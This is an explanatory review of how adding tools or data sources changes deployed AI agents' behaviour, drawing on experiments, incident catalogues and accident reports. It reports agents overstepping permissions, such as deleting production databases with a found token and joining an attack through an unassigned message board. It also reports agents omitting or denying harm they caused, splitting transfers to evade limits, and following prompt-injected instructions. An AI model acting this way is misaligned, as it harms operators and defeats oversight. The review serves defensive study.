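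A language model can come up with the unusual inputs instead of the programmer. Chen and colleagues gave a low-cost OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, the release note, the program's requirements and a typical input, but not the program itself. With up to three inputs from this model, the test accepted 7.0% of wrong repairs. When the researchers asked the model which of its inputs should still produce the old output and kept only those, the test accepted 15.7%, because the model had marked many of the most revealing inputs as no longer relevant. Two weaker models were less useful as test writers.

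When the researchers let models write whole programs instead of choosing fragments, the strongest model's mistakes were the hardest to catch. GPT-5.6-luna was wrong in 23 of the 199 programs that ran cleanly (12%), compared with 43 of 137 (31%) for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. But the unusual input failed to expose 48% of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs and only 11% of the smaller model's. More of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs therefore got past the improved test, about 12 (5.8% of all attempts) compared with about 6 (2.9%). The ranking is uncertain because these counts are small and the smaller model also gave many unusable replies. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a stronger model needs less testing.

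Chen and colleagues got the correct answers by running the old program on the old software. An operator can do the same when a tool changes, but a new tool has no old version, so staff have to work out the correct results themselves.

### From the sandbox to a deployed agent

Most of these experiments used small or older models in simulated environments. They are good at establishing causes because the researchers controlled what changed and knew the right answers. The finding that agents catch wrong values less often than explicit errors is also fairly secure, since it held for models from several companies and for different sets of faults. The percentages are much less likely to apply to other setups. Even within *AgentCheck*, one setup passed almost twice as many bad-data tests as another.

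The experiments also don't show how often a new tool will cause trouble in service, because researchers choose how many faults to introduce. To estimate that, an operator has to multiply the tool's own error rate by the agent's miss rate. If the shop's new courier feed is wrong in 1 lookup in 200, 5 of every 1,000 lookups would be wrong, and an agent with Kraishan's average rates would miss about 2 of them.

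The agent's warnings would not be much use either. It would flag about 3 of the 5 wrong lookups and about 267 of the 995 correct ones, so only about 1% of its warnings would point to a real fault. Staff who had to read 270 warnings to find 3 errors would probably soon stop reading them. The false-alarm rate may be lower for an agent that does the same few tasks every day, but it matters as much as the miss rate, and tests that count only missed faults don't measure it.

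The shop can measure both rates itself. It could give a copy of its agent a few hundred past delivery queries, change some of the courier's answers to false ones, and count how many the agent questions. The test would reflect the shop's own model, instructions and customers, but it would cover only the kinds of false answer that staff thought to include.

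## Experiments on agents: effects of an added tool on tasks that do not need it

A distractor tool is one that an agent can see but doesn't need for its task, such as a shop's refund tool when a customer only wants to know whether a mug is dishwasher-safe. In several experiments that measured how distractors affect the rest of an agent's work, some models lost more than half of their correct answers, and others lost none.

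### Questions that models stop answering

*When Tools Get in the Way* used 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten subjects, with one tool per subject. One question in each pair needed the tool, and the other was an easy question on the same subject that the tool couldn't answer. For example, the weather tool looked up current conditions, and one pair consisted of a question about the weather in Paris and a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

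Six models answered every easy question both without the tool and with it available. The prompt contained no instruction to use or avoid the tool. The average fall in correct answers mentioned earlier, from 98.2% to 63.5%, varied greatly between models.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool visible | Called the tool | Correct, tool visible and extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
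| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

With the tool added, Flash-Lite failed to answer three-quarters of the questions it had answered without it. It called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so wrong calls can't explain most of these failures. It correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but when the weather tool was visible, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool as a sign of which questions it was allowed to answer. Llama, by contrast, called the tool in 76% of trials and often failed to answer afterward.

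The losses were greatest where the tool did something close to what the question asked for. One tool calculated definite integrals, and the easy questions paired with it asked for indefinite ones. The median model answered only 37% of these, compared with a median of 91% for measurement questions.

The researchers then added four sentences to the prompt, telling the model that tools are optional and don't limit what it may answer, and that it should answer from its own knowledge if the tool doesn't fit the question. The average rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

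The instruction also affected the questions that did need the tool. Four of the six models answered fewer of these correctly than before, and GPT-OSS used the tool for 72.4% of them, down from 94.4%. The other two models improved, with Llama rising from 35.0% to 87.2%. A shop that adds such an instruction should therefore test its agent on refund requests as well as all other requests.

Using the tool once didn't reliably fix the problem either. In a further test, the model had already used the tool to answer a question earlier in the same conversation. Of the 1,056 questions it had stopped answering correctly when the tool became visible, it now answered 410 correctly. But it got 232 questions wrong that it had still answered correctly after the tool became visible. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each question was run only once in each condition.

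These results may overstate what would happen at the shop. The experiment compared having no tools with having one. If a model's only tool looks up the weather, that is reasonable evidence that it was set up as a weather assistant, and it might act accordingly. The shop's agent already has lookup tools and instructions that describe its job, so adding a refund tool is weaker evidence that it handles only refunds.

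### Adding a tool compared with rewording one

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* started from one tool and added a second. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 300 conversations that each required one call to the only tool available. They then made one kind of change at a time:

- Adding a second tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.
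- Rewording the description, for example with an outdated example, lowered it by 1.3 points.
- Renaming or reordering the tool's fields lowered it by 0.7 points.

All three changes together lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, hardly more than the extra tool alone. The two smaller losses could be noise, because the model's accuracy with unchanged tools varied by one point between runs. The loss from the extra tool is more convincing, but it is still only 14 conversations out of 300.

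Adding a tool was also the most harmful change in Liu and colleagues' tests of evolving toolsets, but there rewriting a tool's description did almost as much damage. The difference may come from task length. Their agents needed about four calls per task, so a new description could change the whole plan, whereas the model in these conversations had only one call to get right.

Many of the failures were easy to detect. With all three changes in place, Qwen3.5-9B failed 22 conversations that it had previously got right. In 20 of them, its call was invalid or incomplete. Software that sent the errors back to the model for another attempt recovered 19 of the 22. Such a check would not catch Flash-Lite's unhelpful replies about the weather, because they contain no call.

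On another benchmark, the researchers made harsher changes and added three distractors. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.0%, a net loss of five questions out of 200. Under the same changes, Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 questions it had answered correctly before.

### Confusion between tools, or too much text

An extra tool might cause failures because the model picks it by mistake, or because its description lengthens the text the model has to read. An operator would have to hide or rename tools to fix the first problem, but could fix the second by shortening the descriptions.

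Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, gave ten models tasks from seven existing benchmarks, covering web search, programming, mathematics and tool use. The models attempted each task first with that benchmark's own tools and then with the tools from all the benchmarks in one shared list. Every model's average score fell with the shared list, by a relative 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the least and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash at the most. GPT-5 had the highest average both times, but its average dropped from 60.9 to 47.1.

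To look for the cause, Li and colleagues checked which tools Gemini 2.5 Flash had called. In simulated customer service, about 40% of its calls went to tools from other benchmarks, and in one set of web-browsing tasks about half did. Confusion between tools is a likely cause of failure in these tasks. In programming tasks, only 5% to 9% of its calls went to the wrong benchmark's tools, so they suspected the longer text instead.

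The researchers tested the effect of length by shrinking the tool list from 42,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 24,000. They shortened the descriptions, then deleted them, and finally removed tools that no successful run had used. The model's score on the tool-use benchmarks rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%, which suggests that length accounts for little of the loss on those tasks.

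The test isn't conclusive, because deleting the descriptions may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter list. It also left out programming, where the case for blaming the list's length was strongest. On a set of tasks in a computer terminal, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 37.5% to 20.0% even though it seldom called an irrelevant tool, and the cause of that drop remains unclear.

The mathematics benchmark is the closest match to the easy questions in *When Tools Get in the Way*, because it originally came with no tools. Its questions require the model to find figures in long documents and calculate with them. When the shared list of tools was added, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.3% to 24.0%, while GPT-5's stayed at 64.0%.

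The additional tools sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 16.2% to 23.1% on a set of difficult web searches, and several other models also gained on search tasks. In one example, an agent with only web search took six rounds to find a particular language model and learned little about it. With the full list of tools, the agent found one for searching a library of models and got the details directly. The benchmark's designers hadn't considered that tool necessary, and an operator can make the same mistake.

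### Hundreds of tools

An operator might connect tools one at a time and see no harm from any of them, yet end up with a list that is too long for the model. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with more than 300 tools from simulated office, shopping and finance software. It gave four models the same 47 tasks and varied the number of distractors, tools the tasks did not need, from none to the full set.

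GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 became much less successful as the list grew past 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their performance. With only 47 tasks, though, one failure changes the success rate by two percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. The test also covered only added tools that no task needed. It did not cover the combinations of useful tools counted earlier, such as an exchange followed by a refund, which are a separate source of failures.

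*ComplexMCP* tested a natural remedy, showing the model only the tools that looked relevant, and found that the model completed far fewer tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.3% of tasks when it could see every tool, but only 13.5% when software selected the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, and 27.7% when it selected 60. When the model could search for tools as it worked, it completed 36.9%. The selection probably left out tools for steps that the user hadn't mentioned, such as unblocking a recipient before sending a message.

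Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, had more success with a stricter filter. They tested four models on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a full list of 100 tools. The models succeeded 83% of the time on average when they saw the full list, and 99% when they saw only the next tool they needed. However, the software chose that tool using the researchers' records of what information each tool required and produced, so it had done most of the planning before the model made a choice. A simpler filter, which showed the five tools that shared the most words with the task, reduced success to 61%.

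The shop has an easier problem because it has few tools and knows when a refund is possible. It could hide the refund tool until the agent has looked up an eligible order. The agent would then not see the tool in conversations about opening hours, but would still have it whenever it could properly use it.

Hiding tools also saves money. The tool definitions in *ComplexMCP* came to about 30,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash processed them about 12 times in an average task. Providers charge less for repeated text, but an operator still pays for an unused tool at every step where the agent can see it.

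### Keeping to the rules

A tool might also make an agent less careful about the operator's rules. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The bank's rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger ones to get around the limit. The models received the same requests with and without a tool for transferring money.

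With the tool, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of baseline requests. The rate rose to 85% when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment and fell to 12% when it claimed an emergency. Mistral's rates ranged from 0% to 76%. Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but Mistral did in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of request, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models.

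Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes unsafe behaviour. In one sense this must be true, since a model with no transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. The text-only rate of forbidden transfers was therefore zero by design, and the rise from 0% to 85% mostly shows that the model gained the means to break a rule it was already bad at following.

A more interesting possibility is that having a tool makes a model less willing to follow a rule. Llama refused the transfer in words but attempted it when it had the tool, which is some evidence for this. The one refusal the researchers quote mentions the $1,000 limit, but they don't report how many others did. A model that merely replied that it couldn't move money would also have counted as compliant. A fairer comparison would be to ask the text-only model to draft the transfer for a clerk to carry out. If the model kept to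 the limit in its drafts but broke it with the tool, the tool would be the likely cause.

The study also compares attempted violations with completed ones. In one setting the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it let them through. For requests involving arithmetic, the researchers report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. They take the gap as evidence that blocking can hide a model's bad behaviour.

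The counting method may explain the gap. Each setting had 50 trials of each kind of request. If Llama attempted 41 forbidden transfers in each set of 50, its attempt rate was 82%. But only the 41 attempts in the setting where the software allowed them would have succeeded, which is 41% of all 100 trials. The advice to record blocked attempts is still sensible. If the shop's payment system blocks 50 oversized refunds a week, the shop needs to know, because the agent may be making other mistakes that the system doesn't block.

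A limit on single payments wouldn't catch everything in this test. In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer and the model made two $1,000 transfers, each within the limit. The shop could guard against split refunds by capping the total refunded on each order.

### Refusing harmful requests

Most models refuse some requests because the answer could help someone do harm. Two studies found that connecting a read-only data source made models refuse less often, although it gave them no new way to act on the world.

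In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues gave four small open models and GPT-4o-mini access to Wikipedia or the open web. With this access, the models generally refused fewer harmful requests. A reminder to consider safety often restored some refusals, but the results were inconsistent.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) chose the web page themselves so that they could vary its content. Pages on the topic of a harmful request made models more likely to comply, even when the pages warned against the activity. These were ordinary pages that nobody had tampered with, and the harmful material in the answers came from the model's own knowledge. On average, models complied less when they fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterward. Some of the overall effect may come from wording, because the requests that came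 with a page also told the model to base its answer on the page.

Few of the shop's customers will ask for anything dangerous. But adding web search so that the agent can look up washing instructions may also change how it responds to requests that have nothing to do with mugs, and tests of the search function alone wouldn't reveal that change.

### How long the effects last

None of these experiments followed an agent for weeks after a tool was added, so they can't show directly whether the effects fade. There is little reason to expect them to fade through use, because an agent doesn't become familiar with a tool just by using it. A model that declines to answer questions about mugs on the day the refund tool is added will probably still decline in the third month.

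Operators could end some of these effects by rewriting the instructions, hiding the tool when it isn't needed or switching to another model, and the rise in failures would then be temporary. But they have to notice the problem first. When the agent politely replies that it can only help with refunds, no error message appears, and staff who are watching the new tool will be reading the refund conversations rather than the ones where other requests are turned away. Without a repair, lost answers, wrong choices of tool and weaker refusals will all remain more common. Forbidden payments will remain possible for as long as the agent can pay, even if repairs make them rarer.

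A new tool's effect on other tasks can easily be larger than its direct effect. In the earlier example, 800 of the shop's 1,000 weekly conversations are not about refunds. If the refund tool caused failures in an extra 4.7% of them, as the distractor did for Qwen3.5-9B, the shop would have about 38 more failures a week, more than twice the 15 extra failures in the example. With a model like Grok 4.1 Fast, there might be no extra failures in these conversations.

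### Whether stronger models escape

Stronger models often lose less performance when tools are added. Among the three Gemini 2.5 models in *When Tools Get in the Way*, the weakest dropped 76 percentage points and the strongest 34. In Suresh Babu and Iyer's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 94% of the time with one tool visible and 48% with all 100. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded every time in both cases.

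There are clear exceptions, however. GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small model, lost about one point where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers. GPT-5 had the best average in Li, Ming and colleagues' comparison but lost 23% of its score when it saw the shared list, whereas the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less than 10%. How a company trains its model to treat tools seems to matter at least as much as the model's general ability. An operator therefore can't rely on a high overall ranking as evidence that a new tool won't hurt performance on other tasks.

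Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models are probably harder to distract. The results with 300 tools suggest this, since only the two newer of the four models coped. The evidence on refusals is less encouraging, because Nawal and colleagues saw similar patterns in several leading commercial models. Even a model that always ignores the refund tool when it should can still get the amount wrong when a customer is owed a refund.

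## Deployed agents: incident catalogues and accident reports

Records of real failures might show how often a new tool causes trouble in ordinary use, which experiments can't. Researchers published several large collections of these records in 2026, but none of the four main ones includes how long a tool had been connected when an agent failed, or how many tasks agents had completed without failing. The collections therefore show which kinds of failure occur, but not whether failures become more common after a tool or data source is added. Accident reports give more detail, and in the best documented cases the agent had dangerous access that was not new.

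### Four collections of failures

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a catalogue of incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents searched the web, found 253 incidents and checked each record against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account of what went wrong. The checks led to corrections in 76 records, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Of the 253 incidents, 199 met all three criteria for inclusion: the sources supported the incident, an action chosen by the agent involved had caused the harm, and researchers could reproduce it without training a model.

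Of the 199 incidents, 72 did harm in ordinary use, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns. Planted instructions caused the most incidents (82), but nearly all of these were demonstrations. Of the 72 that did harm in ordinary use, 62 had no attacker. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or amount. In another 21, it took a drastic step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm.

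In one of these incidents, which resembles the shop's problem with dollars and cents, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet got the unit wrong and gave away tokens worth about $441,000. When Wang and colleagues simulated the incident, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never overpaid in 60 sessions, but the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B did.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record must have a source and a supporting quotation. The registry is broader than ROGUE-AI because it includes autonomous machines that don't use generative AI, cases in which an AI system was only the target, and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Of the 487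 records, 184 describe real harm, and most of the others describe vulnerabilities or research demonstrations.

The two catalogues differ in how much of the harm they record involved no attacker. For generative AI systems that acted themselves, the registry has 81 records of real harm, and 34 of them (42%) had no attacker. In ROGUE-AI, the share with no attacker is 86%. Different periods and inclusion rules may explain part of the gap. The results also depend heavily on where the researchers looked. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share of records about these generative AI systems that involved real harm rose from 24% to 40%. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

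*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The study excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. It classifies 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused any known harm. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 of the 290, failures of the surrounding software's safeguards to 218, and users' decisions to switch on automatic approval to 80.

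For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular software projects and analysed a sample of 385. They are sometimes wrongly credited with studying 13,602 faults in 40 agent systems. Of the sample, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. Most are therefore ordinary bugs that programmers found and fixed, and they may never have affected a deployed agent.

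Even so, the sample offers some evidence that changes cause faults. The researchers attributed 21.9% of the faults to "dependency drift", meaning changes in outside software that a project relies on. In one example, tests for Microsoft's AutoGen framework began failing after OpenAI changed its programming interface. Only 11 of the 385 faults involved an agent calling a tool incorrectly or calling a defective one.

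| Catalogue | Main sources | What one record describes | Records | Records of real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Web reports, checked against more detailed sources | An incident caused by an agent's action | 199 | 72 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of source | An event, attack campaign or vulnerability | 487 | 184 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Mostly GitHub problem reports | Misuse of files, or a weakness that allows it | 290 | 158 |
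| Shah and colleagues | Problem reports and code changes in 40 projects | A software fault | 385 analysed | Not recorded |

### Why the counts can't show a rise

ROGUE-AI's incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, or about sevenfold per month. It's tempting to conclude that agents are becoming more dangerous. But the number of public reports, $N$, depends on three things:

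$$N = E \times h \times v$$

Here $E$ is the number of tasks agents carry out, $h$ is the number of failures per task, and $v$ is the share of failures that someone reports publicly. If neither use nor reporting changed, the failure rate rose sevenfold. If use grew fivefold and the share reported doubled, the failure rate fell by 29%. The catalogue measures only $N$, so it can't show which of these happened.

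Reporting has probably changed. About 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from tests that AI companies ran themselves, so some of the rise may reflect companies publishing more of their results. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't be used to estimate failure rates, partly because people seldom report cases where safeguards worked.

The coding agent Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, and its competitor Codex for 61. We can't say which is more likely to damage files without knowing how much people used each one.

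Checking whether failures cluster after a tool or data source is added requires the date of the addition, which none of the four catalogues records. ROGUE-AI labels each incident by setting, cause, attacker and harm, and by whether the agent's decision mattered and whether reproducing the incident would require training. The file study records what the agent did to the files and whether the user noticed and could recover them. Shah and colleagues record the type of fault, its symptom and its cause. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 records.

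Larger collections have the same gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases. The researchers wanted to compare how operators had set up their agents, but the reports rarely described details such as approval rules or permitted actions consistently enough. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) includes a useful category for valid requests that fail because an outside tool has changed or gone down. Li and colleagues also warn that their 1,196 failures from GitHub show what people report there, which may differ from what is common.

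Adding a connection date to each record wouldn't be enough to show that new tools are riskier than old ones, because new tools could account for many failures just by being numerous. Suppose the number of connected tools doubles every three months, nobody disconnects any, and every tool causes failures at the same constant rate. Half of all connected tools would then always be less than three months old, and they would cause half of all failures.

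Failure counts can also hide an early peak in the failure rate. If a tool causes 30 failures in 10,000 tasks in its first month and 60 failures in 60,000 tasks over the next eleven, the later period has twice as many failures, but the rate has fallen from 3 per 1,000 tasks to 1.

### PocketOS: a forgotten permission

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live production database and its backups with one request to the company's hosting provider, Railway. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's own account of the incident.

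Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes and did not ask for confirmation.

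Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same request deleted both. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy until Railway restored the data from backups stored elsewhere, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

The agent's reasons are less certain than its actions. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution because some of the details come from the agent's own explanation. This caution seems wise because in Wang and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions and omitted or denied it in its final message in 77 of them.

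The token was more powerful than PocketOS had realised, and it wasn't a new tool that the company had chosen to give its agent. It is unclear how long the token had existed. Even with a complete record, the "addition" could be dated to when PocketOS created the token, when someone saved it in that file, when the agent gained access to the file or when the agent found it. The failure may have come long after the token was created, but it apparently happened the first time the agent used it.

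The risk begins when the agent can first use a permission, whether or not anyone knows it can. An operator who reviews only the agent's official tool list will miss permissions that no one knew it had. If the shop's agent can read a folder that contains a payment key, for example, it may already be able to issue refunds.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of agents' hacking abilities. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of an investigation by the evaluator METR, agents given an impossible task found that they could reach agents in other test environments through an internal software store. One opened a message board there, about 1,200 agents used it, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Although this happened during evaluations rather than everyday work, these agents also used a connection that nobody had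 assigned to them.

Wang and colleagues tested the first step of this incident with 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave half of the copies a task that they couldn't finish because a decryption key had gone to a different agent. When a line in the configuration listed a message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their key, the first after 62 seconds. When the line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. Telling the agents about one extra channel was therefore enough to change what some of them did.

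### Replit: a hazard that does not wear off

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the reports, it happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt this situation to test the explanation. They asked agents to fix a bug in a small application whose automated tests reset a table in the production database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work would erase 1,206 live records. In an otherwise identical version, the tests used a temporary database. Current models erased the live records in about half of the sessions with the production database, and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

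This is good evidence that the shared database can cause such a deletion, though the result depends on the details of the reconstruction. In the same test, two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three attempts.

The test doesn't show whether newness played a part, because a shared database is no less dangerous after a year of use. But it does suggest that an agent is unfamiliar with a system when it doesn't know how that system differs from most others. Running tests after a repair is normally good practice, and it was harmful here only because of an unusual feature of this system. Without a stored note about that feature, the same agent could make the same mistake in its next session.

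Telling the agent about the hazard reduced harm more than repeating the user's rule. The researchers added a note after every tool output in the simulated incidents that each model repeated most often, where harm had occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. A note that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests delete the production database, reduced harm to 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other four models. Harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when the note restated the user's rule, and in 83% to 98% when it was an irrelevant note of the same length.

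An operator who connects a new tool could apply this by having the tool itself return such warnings. For example, the shop's refund tool could return a warning that a request with no amount will refund the whole charge. The agent would then see the warning every time it issues a refund.

### Failures during and after installation

A few reports do describe an addition going wrong. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it. The user lost the settings and access tokens for every server already connected. The installation caused this loss before the new tool had done anything, so the tool's own failure rate was irrelevant. Starting up a chemical plant or reinstalling an aircraft part after an overhaul is often dangerous in the same way.

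A new data source can also cause harm by returning too much text. Many agents compress a conversation when it grows too long for the model, and instructions can be lost as a result. ROGUE-AI includes a case in which a user told an assistant built on the OpenClaw software only to suggest which emails to delete. A long inbox triggered compression, the instruction was lost, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. Zhong and colleagues found cases of lost instructions in 28 of their 290 reports.

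This can happen even when the data source contains no errors. If the shop's new delivery feed returns pages of tracking history for each parcel, a rule that a staff member gave the agent early in the conversation could disappear halfway through. The problem would appear only in long conversations, so short test queries wouldn't reveal it.

### A television season that an agent probably did not delete

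*TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relays an October 2026 report from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* about the reality show *The Challenge*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the season's finished episodes, and that the agent had deleted them all. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

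The story spread quickly. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026) treated the claim as disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* named the agent in its headline, but the article mentioned that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor". The article also speculated that the agent's job might have involved managing files.

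Four days later, Priestley (2026) reported TV4's finding more clearly in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. A person had deleted the show by mistake, a backup had failed, and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again and the premiere moved to 2027.

TV4 has an interest in how the public sees the accident, and *Aftonbladet*'s sources may have known something that TV4's investigation missed. But a named broadcaster's investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, and Wang and colleagues list the case as one of two in their collection that the sources contradict. It shouldn't count as a failure that followed the addition of a tool or data source. A catalogue based on headlines would have included it, with a cause and an approximate connection date that were both probably wrong.

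### What a useful record would contain

These cases suggest what an incident report would need to include before anyone could use it to study additions:

- The date when the agent could first use each tool, credential or data source, and the date of the last change to it.
- Whether the failed task used the addition, or the agent merely had it available.
- When the failure happened, when someone noticed it, and how. In the file study, users discovered the harm only later in about 10% of the reports that gave this information.
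- The number of tasks the agent had completed before and since the addition, including those that went well.
- Any repairs, and a label that identifies the integration, so that ten failures of one bad connection don't look like ten bad connections.

Operators could probably find most of this in their own logs. The harder problem is that operators who connect a tool without trouble don't file reports, so even perfect incident records wouldn't be enough to estimate how likely a new tool is to fail.

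They could, however, show whether failures cluster after additions, if researchers compared each failed agent with itself at other times. Suppose 100 operators report one failure each and share a year of logs. The first weeks after an addition contain 10% of the agents' tasks but 30 of the 100 failures. The formula used earlier for chemical plants then gives

$$\frac{0.30/0.10}{0.70/0.90} \approx 3.9$$

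A task in those weeks would be almost four times as likely to produce a reported failure as a task in other weeks. The comparison doesn't require data on agents that never failed, and an operator who is careless all year doesn't distort it.

Uneven attention could still distort it. If operators watched new tools more closely and were therefore twice as likely to notice and report a failure throughout those first weeks, the true factor would be about 1.9. Researchers could reduce this problem by checking a random sample of tasks from both periods with equal care, which would also uncover some unnoticed failures.

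## Security evidence: hostile tools, changed tools and planted content

Most of the real harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue involved no attacker. Attackers still deserve separate treatment because they choose when to strike, so a new tool's clean early record is much weaker evidence of safety from them than from ordinary faults.

Their usual method is prompt injection. The attacker puts text in a tool's description or output in the hope that the agent will obey it as an instruction. The model reads the operator's rules, the customer's message, the tool descriptions and the tool results together, and nothing in MCP reliably separates instructions from information.

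### How a working tool can help an attacker

A tool can help an attacker even if it does exactly what its developer promised. It may bring in text from strangers, give the agent access to private data, or let the agent send data or money out, and an email tool does all three.

Suppose the courier's delivery feed includes a notes field that drivers and recipients can fill in. While the shop's agent can only look things up, a false note can at worst cause a wrong answer about a parcel. The refund tool is also fairly safe on its own, because the agent checks what customers ask for against the shop's records and policy. With both tools connected, a delivery note that resembles a manager's approval could lead the agent to pay a refund that no manager approved. Neither tool has malfunctioned, and testing each one separately would have found nothing wrong.

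If the shop sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, a thief can profit only from refunds on their own purchases. An email tool would be more dangerous here than the refund tool, since the agent can look up every customer's address and order history and could then email that data to anyone.

Stealing data this way generally takes one tool of each kind. An agent with $u$ sources of strangers' text, $p$ sources of private data and $s$ ways to send data out has

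$$u \times p \times s$$

possible routes for a theft. With two, three and one of them, there are six routes, and a second outgoing channel makes twelve. The same channel would add none to an agent that never reads strangers' text. Many of these routes would fail in practice, but the operator can't judge the new tool without looking at what the agent already has.

### Hostile tools, changed tools and planted content

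Some tools are hostile from the start. Jiang and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills (packaged procedures for agents) in a major marketplace. The skills stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. A hostile tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it, because its description is in the agent's context and can include instructions for misusing the operator's other tools.

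Other tools become hostile after the operator has approved them. The developer, or someone who has taken over the developer's account, can change the tool's description or code. If only the code changes, the description the model reads stays the same and gives no sign of the change.

The third possibility is that a legitimate tool returns planted content. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list emails, documents and code repositories as typical places for such content. In a test by the security company Reco, a note in a customer record contained an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. The agent, which ran on Claude Fable, made the query even though its system prompt told it to treat such fields as data, never follow instructions in them and flag any it found. It told the user it was checking for an existing deal. This is one example that a vendor chose to publish, so it doesn't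 show how often such attacks work, but it closely resembles the case of the courier's delivery notes.

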